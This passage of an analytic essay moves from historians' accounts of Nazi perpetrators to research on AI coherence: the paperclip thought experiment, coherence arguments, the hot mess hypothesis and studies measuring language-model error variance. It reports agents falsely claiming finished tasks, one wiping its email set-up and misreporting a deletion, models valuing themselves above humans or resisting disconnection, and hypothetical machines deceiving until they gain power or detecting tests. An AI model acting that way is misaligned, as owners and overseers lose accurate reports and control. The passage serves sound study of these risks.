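"Functionalists" doubted that the regime was so orderly. The German historians Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen described a tangle of offices with overlapping powers. Broszat argued in 1977 that the genocide grew partly out of improvisation. In his account, officials deported Jews to the east with nowhere to put them, and when the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, they began to treat murder as a way out of a problem they had created. Mommsen called the wider process "cumulative radicalisation". Hitler often avoided settling disputes between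 his subordinates, so rivals competed for his favour by proposing ever harsher measures.

In a 1993 essay, Ian Kershaw combined the two accounts using the phrase "working towards the Führer", taken from a Nazi official's 1934 speech. The official had told his colleagues not to wait for orders but to work out what Hitler would want and do it. In Kershaw's view, Hitler set the direction, while ambitious people below him competed to supply the plans.

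The killing of psychiatric patients illustrates how this could work. Hitler ordered it himself, and Lifton puts the number of victims at more than 100,000. After the programme officially stopped in August 1941, some doctors kept killing patients with drugs or starvation, sometimes on their own initiative. Meanwhile, staff from the programme went to Poland to set up extermination camps.

The regime also had conflicting goals, since it needed workers for the war but was murdering people who could work. SS doctors at Auschwitz had to balance the two. They spared some prisoners as labourers but sent sick prisoners to be gassed if recovery would take more than two or three weeks. The conflict gave some prisoners a chance to survive but did not challenge the killing itself.

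If Kershaw is right, the Nazi state's offices fought over who should act and how, but broadly shared the aim of getting rid of the Jews, so their rivalry made the state more destructive. At General Motors, by contrast, the barriers between departments mainly caused delay. The rivalry also spread the work among many officials, each of whom could think of himself as responsible for very little. Historians can't establish whether a better-organised government under Hitler would have killed fewer people, since it might have improvised less but planned more.

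### The people who refused

Lifton's doctors, de Swaan's defendants and Eichmann all attracted attention because of the harm they did. To show that division makes people more likely to kill, a researcher would also have to know how common division was among people in the same position who refused. If 60% of killers and 60% of those who refused kept their work and their consciences apart, keeping them apart would not explain the killing.

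Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) comes closer than most studies to such a comparison. It follows a German police battalion that shot Jews in occupied Poland. Before the first massacre, in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of roughly 500 men accepted at once, and others dropped out after the shooting began. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to shoot avoided it.

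Men who refused usually said they were too weak, not that the killing was wrong. Dr A gave much the same reason in Berlin. The men may have meant it, or they may have chosen the excuse their comrades would find easiest to forgive. Browning relied mainly on interrogations from the 1960s, when men risked prosecution if they admitted to killing willingly. These records can show that refusal was possible, but they are not reliable evidence of whether the men who refused were less divided than those who fired.

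Researchers also lack a common measure of division. Lifton inferred a second self from interviews, Frimer and colleagues counted themes in people's speech, and Kruglanski's theory concerns the relative strength of needs. Eichmann would seem divided if judged by his horror at the shootings, but single-minded if judged by his aims. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether mass murderers were, on the whole, more divided than award-winning volunteers.

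Individual cases can still refute sweeping claims. Eichmann is strong evidence that a person with settled convictions can do enormous harm, so inner division is not necessary for such harm. Dr B, if Dr A described him accurately, shows that strong inner resistance does not always prevent it. Dr A's own resistance did keep him from doing selections, but only because someone in Berlin was willing to excuse him.

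Divided and single-minded perpetrators may also have depended on each other. Dr B could not do selections until Mengele, who had no such difficulty, taught him how to think about them. A camp staffed only by men like Dr B might have struggled to keep the selections going, but a few men like Mengele could not have done all the work.

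## Inconsistency and harm in AI systems

Writers on the dangers of AI have mostly feared single-minded machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it became powerful enough, it would turn everything within reach into paperclips or the means of making them, regardless of what happened to people. Bostrom argues that a machine at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Like Gibbard's coherent Caligula, the paperclip machine could do enormous harm without being inconsistent.

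The story assumes that a very capable machine would pursue one goal consistently. Theorists first debated this assumption using the mathematics of rational choice. More recently, researchers have looked for evidence in language models' mistakes.

### Whether capable machines must become coherent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to start the field of AI safety, defends the assumption in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He begins with money pumps, but also gives an example in which no trader exploits the agent. Robert runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. A liver transplant would cost $1,000,000 and save one child, while a dialysis machine would cost $100,000 and save three people. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives for less money. Unless his choices fit some consistent price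 per life, he could save more people by rearranging his spending, apart from complications over options too large for his budget.

Arkes and colleagues found no real people whom traders had turned into money pumps, but Robert's losses don't depend on anyone exploiting him. Any agent with limited resources can waste them in this way. If engineers keep making a machine less wasteful, it should increasingly act as though it were maximising a single utility function. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that people may be unable to detect the inconsistencies that remain in a very powerful machine. They also couldn't infer what the machine valued from its coherence, since Robert would be just as coherent if he counted one ten-year-old as equal to five seventy-year-olds.

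Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that coherence in this sense rules out almost nothing. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour can be coherent, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history highest. For example, a robot that spins on the spot all day maximises a function that gives 1 to spinning all day and 0 to everything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to the premises that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. So a machine that maximises some utility function won't necessarily pursue goals as the paperclip machine does.

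Shah's objection is somewhat weaker if engineers also know what the machine would do in other circumstances. If the robot drives to its charger when its battery runs low, a function that rewards only spinning no longer fits its behavior. But Yudkowsky's argument still depends on an assumption about what machines are likely to value. For example, Robert wastes money only because he wants to save lives, and a manager who valued that exact pattern of spending for its own sake would waste nothing.

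Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments may create pressure against behaviour that they permit. The spinning robot may be coherent, but if a machine already has preferences about outcomes and its own choices keep frustrating them, correcting this will tend to make it better at bringing about the outcomes it prefers. This pressure doesn't apply to a system without preferences that its choices could thwart, and it is unclear how many AI systems have such preferences.

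The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further than Shah. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that no one has proved that an agent must act like a maximiser of expected utility or else risk pursuing a strategy that is worse than another available one. Some theorems do show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts like such a maximiser, but they aren't about that risk. Money-pump arguments are, but they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false, so they aren't theorems.

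One disputed axiom requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to value them equally. Suppose a booking program has no preference between a train ticket and a theatre ticket, and still has none if someone adds a $1 voucher to the train ticket. It therefore doesn't value the two tickets equally, because if it did, it would prefer the train ticket with the voucher. A trader might get it to swap the train ticket and voucher for the theatre ticket, and then the theatre ticket for the train ticket alone, so that it loses $1. But it could avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it had already turned down.

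Defenders of the axiom reply that a program with no preference between two things will accept a swap between them, so a trader can always arrange a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. This assumes that the program ignores what it has already given up, which a program with a memory needn't do. Thornley also notes that philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that agents *ought* to satisfy an axiom, whereas AI safety researchers use them to predict that advanced machines *will*. That prediction requires evidence about how these machines are trained.

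### The hot mess hypothesis

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, an idea he called the "hot mess theory of intelligence". He observed that humans seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue changing goals and sabotage themselves. When language models misbehave, they rarely seem to be pursuing some other goal, and a slight change in the wording of a request can change what they do. He also argued that pursuing only one goal is a severe constraint, which becomes harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

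He tested the idea by asking 14 scientists he knew for help. Four of the volunteers listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 in all. Five volunteers ranked everything on the list by intelligence, and six others by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each of three groups (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The volunteers also considered the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

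Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and the volunteers disagreed widely about coherence. He asked them to judge both how well a single utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. The answers can differ, since a surgeon who paints, gardens and sits on the parish council has no single goal, but her activities need not interfere with each other.

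Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, his post about the survey, suggested that the volunteers had confused coherence with simplicity. One gave the example of an oak tree, which seems coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe, but which wouldn't pull a lever to get water when it was dry. The same commenter thought the choice of organisations could have produced the correlation. If organisations become well known by being either intelligent or coherent, the famous ones that lack one quality will usually have the other.

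Even if more intelligent agents do tend to be less coherent, intelligent machines might not be safe. One commenter imagined amoebas reassuring themselves that humans are too muddled to threaten them, although people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this objection, suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 80 to 30 percent, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 30.

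### Measuring the errors of language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with measurements of language models' mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the co-authors. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an error of 4 (2 squared), all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time also has an error of 4, but all of it comes from variance because its average answer is right. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. For a set of questions, the researchers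 divided the total variance by the total error.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, which contain multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, they used ten sets of worked examples per question and collected three answers with each, so the variance includes the effect of irrelevant changes in the examples. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real software problems and the results are checked automatically. The researchers also asked questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to disconnection. They report that Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to one safety question on almost every attempt, though they chose that question as an especially variable example.

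In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into those longer and those shorter than that question's median. The two groups had similar average accuracy, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts.

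The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions and more incoherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

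Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI system that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They don't extend this conclusion to systems whose trainers chose the wrong goal. As such a system became more capable, its random errors might shrink while it pursued the wrong goal more reliably. The commercial models in the study date from 2025, so the trends may differ in later models.

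### When a better system scores as more incoherent

Because error-incoherence is a share of a system's error, it can rise as the system improves. Suppose a system tries to fix a program that has to pass one test, and passes with probability *p*. It scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the target is 1. The formula that Hägele and colleagues used for software tasks then gives:

- error = 1 − *p*
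- squared bias = (1 − *p*)²
- variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, provided that the system sometimes fails.

| Chance of passing | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The system that passes 99 percent of the time is the most incoherent by this measure, although it has the least variance in the table.

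Two systems can have the same accuracy across several tests but different error-incoherence. For example, a system that always passes five tests and always fails another five has an error-incoherence of 0, while a system with an even chance of passing each of the ten has an error-incoherence of 0.5. Both pass half the tests on average. The longer and shorter attempts had similar accuracy, so a difference in accuracy can't easily explain why the longer ones were more incoherent.

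The arithmetic also doesn't explain why error-incoherence rose on questions that needed more reasoning. Models answered fewer of these questions correctly, which would lower error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test. If the wrong answers were equally scattered, error-incoherence would also fall on multiple-choice questions scored by squared error. The errors must have become less consistent for some other reason.

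Comparisons between small and large models are harder to interpret, because larger models are more accurate. If a model's chance of passing a hard test rises from 30 to 50 percent, its error-incoherence rises from 0.3 to 0.5 even if it has become no more erratic in any ordinary sense. On easy questions, the measure may fall because the remaining errors are ones the model always makes. Some of these apparent errors may be due to faulty answer keys, which the researchers assumed were correct. A model that always gave the right answer to a question with a faulty key would count as consistently wrong.

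### What the critics dispute

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM complains that Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence in a technical sense but drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. By their measure, a nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would seem perfectly coherent. One of Hägele's co-authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and said that they had measured only how consistent errors are between attempts, not how often models make errors or whether the errors within one attempt are related. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

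RobertM also thinks the paper overstated the results for larger models. In one family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three kinds of evidence, but those two were his survey and the small models trained on the mathematical task. The evidence on size remains mixed for ordinary language models.

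Another commenter pointed out that acting at random is sometimes the best policy. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will soon start losing. This is a reason not to treat all variation as error, though it doesn't affect the results on questions with one right answer.

The more serious dispute is about deception. RobertM says the paper all but rules out, by assumption, machines that behave well until they have a chance to do harm. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a machine would have high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. He is right about the definition, but the experiments measured bias only on the tasks the researchers set. A deceptive machine might make only random errors on those tasks, and its score would not show what it would do once it had power.

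Sohl-Dickstein also thinks a model with little bias and more variance would be less dangerous, because any harmful goal it pursued would differ between runs and change over time. But a harmful plan may need to work only once. If one run in 100 competently pursued a harmful goal from start to finish, a company running 10,000 copies could expect about 100 such runs.

Another criticism is that longer attempts at the same question may vary more because of the question, whichever model answers it. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of the possible answers seem plausible, whereas a long one can make a case for any of them. The study gives some reason to doubt that long reasoning causes incoherent errors. When models had a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Larger budgets may also have changed how the models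 checked their work, so this doesn't settle the matter. For now, there is better evidence that long reasoning predicts inconsistent errors than that it causes them.

### Coherent preferences in larger models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025) seems to contradict the hot mess hypothesis. The researchers repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes, then tested how well a single utility scale, with some random variation, could explain the choices. Larger models had more coherent preferences, but these weren't always benign. In some cases, a model valued itself above some humans.

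Both findings can be correct because they concern different properties. Suppose a small model and a large one each choose between outcomes A, B and C.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 60% | 90% |
| Chooses B over C | 60% | 90% |
| Chooses A over C | 45% | 95% |

The small model usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so its majority choices form a loop. The large model's choices rank A first, B second and C last, so it is more coherent by the kind of test that Mazeika and colleagues used. If A is counted as the right answer whenever the choice is between A and B, the small model's error-incoherence on that question is 0.6 and the large model's is 0.9. The large model makes fewer errors, but variation accounts for a larger share of its error.

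The tasks differed too, since Mazeika and colleagues asked for brief choices between imagined outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherent errors in long pieces of work. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still be erratic when it tried to bring one about. Similarly, the family doctor can say clearly that caution matters more than the queue and then prescribe the pill. Stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when it can act.

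### Reports that don't match actions

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave several language-model agents email accounts, file storage, access to a chat service and the ability to run commands on a computer. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes trying to mislead them. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that it hadn't.

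In one case, someone other than the agent's owner asked the agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the email provider's server. The researchers were looking for failures, so such cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

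An agent's report can fail to match its actions for several reasons. The agent may have misunderstood what a command did, so its report was false but consistent with its other information. It may have reported success without checking, perhaps because training had rewarded answers that sounded helpful. Or it may have concealed information that the task had failed. Only concealment would be deception, but in each case the owner might rely on a false report. Similarly, a company's published code of ethics can mislead its drivers even if no manager meant it to.

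Language-model agents may be too inconsistent to count as normal agents. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett have argued that people can attribute beliefs and goals to something only if its behaviour is reasonably consistent. If a model answers that it would accept disconnection, then refuses when asked again in the same words, attributing either preference to it doesn't predict what it will do. Describing the model as having several separate sets of beliefs, as Egan describes people, may not help either, since the theorist might need a new set each time the question is asked.

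On List and Pettit's account, though, an agent needs only to pursue goals in light of how it represents the world. A programming system does something like this when it spends an hour running a test, detecting the failure and changing the code until the test passes. Lindsay's *Structural Morality* also treats agency as a matter of degree. Such a system might be an agent during a single task even if nothing unites its behaviour across tasks.

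If so, 30 answers to one question may come from 30 short-lived agents that disagree rather than one agent that contradicts itself. Hägele and colleagues would then have conducted something like the noise audit of insurance underwriters. A company that uses the model would still act inconsistently, since each answer commits it, just as each underwriter's quotation commits the insurer. But it would be unclear whether anyone had suffered agency harm. The inconsistency would mainly harm people who had relied on the company to treat them alike.

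### Erratic and consistent failures

Two hypothetical systems calculate drug doses for 100,000 hospital patients. Each gets 1,000 doses wrong, and the mistakes are equally dangerous. The first makes its mistakes at random, while the second always miscalculates for patients with a certain kidney disease.

A simple safeguard is to run the calculation twice and call a pharmacist if the results differ. If the random mistakes are independent, both calculations will be wrong for only about 10 patients. The second system will calculate the same wrong dose both times for all 1,000 kidney patients, so the safeguard won't protect any of them. The consistent fault is also unfair, because it always affects the same group. But once someone notices the pattern, a single correction may protect every kidney patient, while the random fault may have no such fix.

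Neither erratic nor consistent faults are always easier to catch in testing. An erratic fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has about a 97 percent chance of escaping a test with 30 attempts. A consistent fault will show up the first time the system is tested on the kind of patient that triggers it, but a test without such patients will miss it. Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherence is less likely to surprise people because it will be obvious throughout a system's development, which is plausible for frequent mistakes but not for rare ones.

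Consistent failure is worse than erratic failure when a system pursues a harmful goal and can respond to people who try to stop it, because it can work around safeguards in a way that a randomly failing system would not. Erratic failure can be just as bad when a single action is irreversible, such as deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, because repeating the task and averaging the results can't restore the records.

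The damage from a real incident won't show on its own whether the failure was consistent or erratic. To investigate why the agent in *Agents of Chaos* wiped its email set-up, investigators could restore the computer to its earlier state and repeat the request many times. If the agent wiped its email in 28 of 30 attempts, the failure would be consistent, while a different response each time would suggest an erratic one. They could also change irrelevant details, such as the name of the person asking, to see whether these affected the result.

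A repeated mistake doesn't by itself reveal a harmful goal, since the agent might lack the ability to do better. Investigators could give it a tool for deleting one message. If it deleted only the secret, it probably wiped its email earlier because it had no way to delete a single message. To find out whether it concealed failures, they could tell it on some attempts that someone would check its work. False reports that appeared mainly when it expected no check would be evidence of concealment.

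Investigators would also have to examine the original run in detail, because an agent can pursue a harmful goal coherently once and never again. Signs of this would include many steps towards the same outcome and new methods after earlier ones had failed. The agent's written reasoning might help, but it may not accurately describe what caused its actions. A replay could also mislead investigators if the agent detected the test and behaved differently. They could repeat the incident faithfully only if someone had saved the files, messages and exact model version from before it happened.
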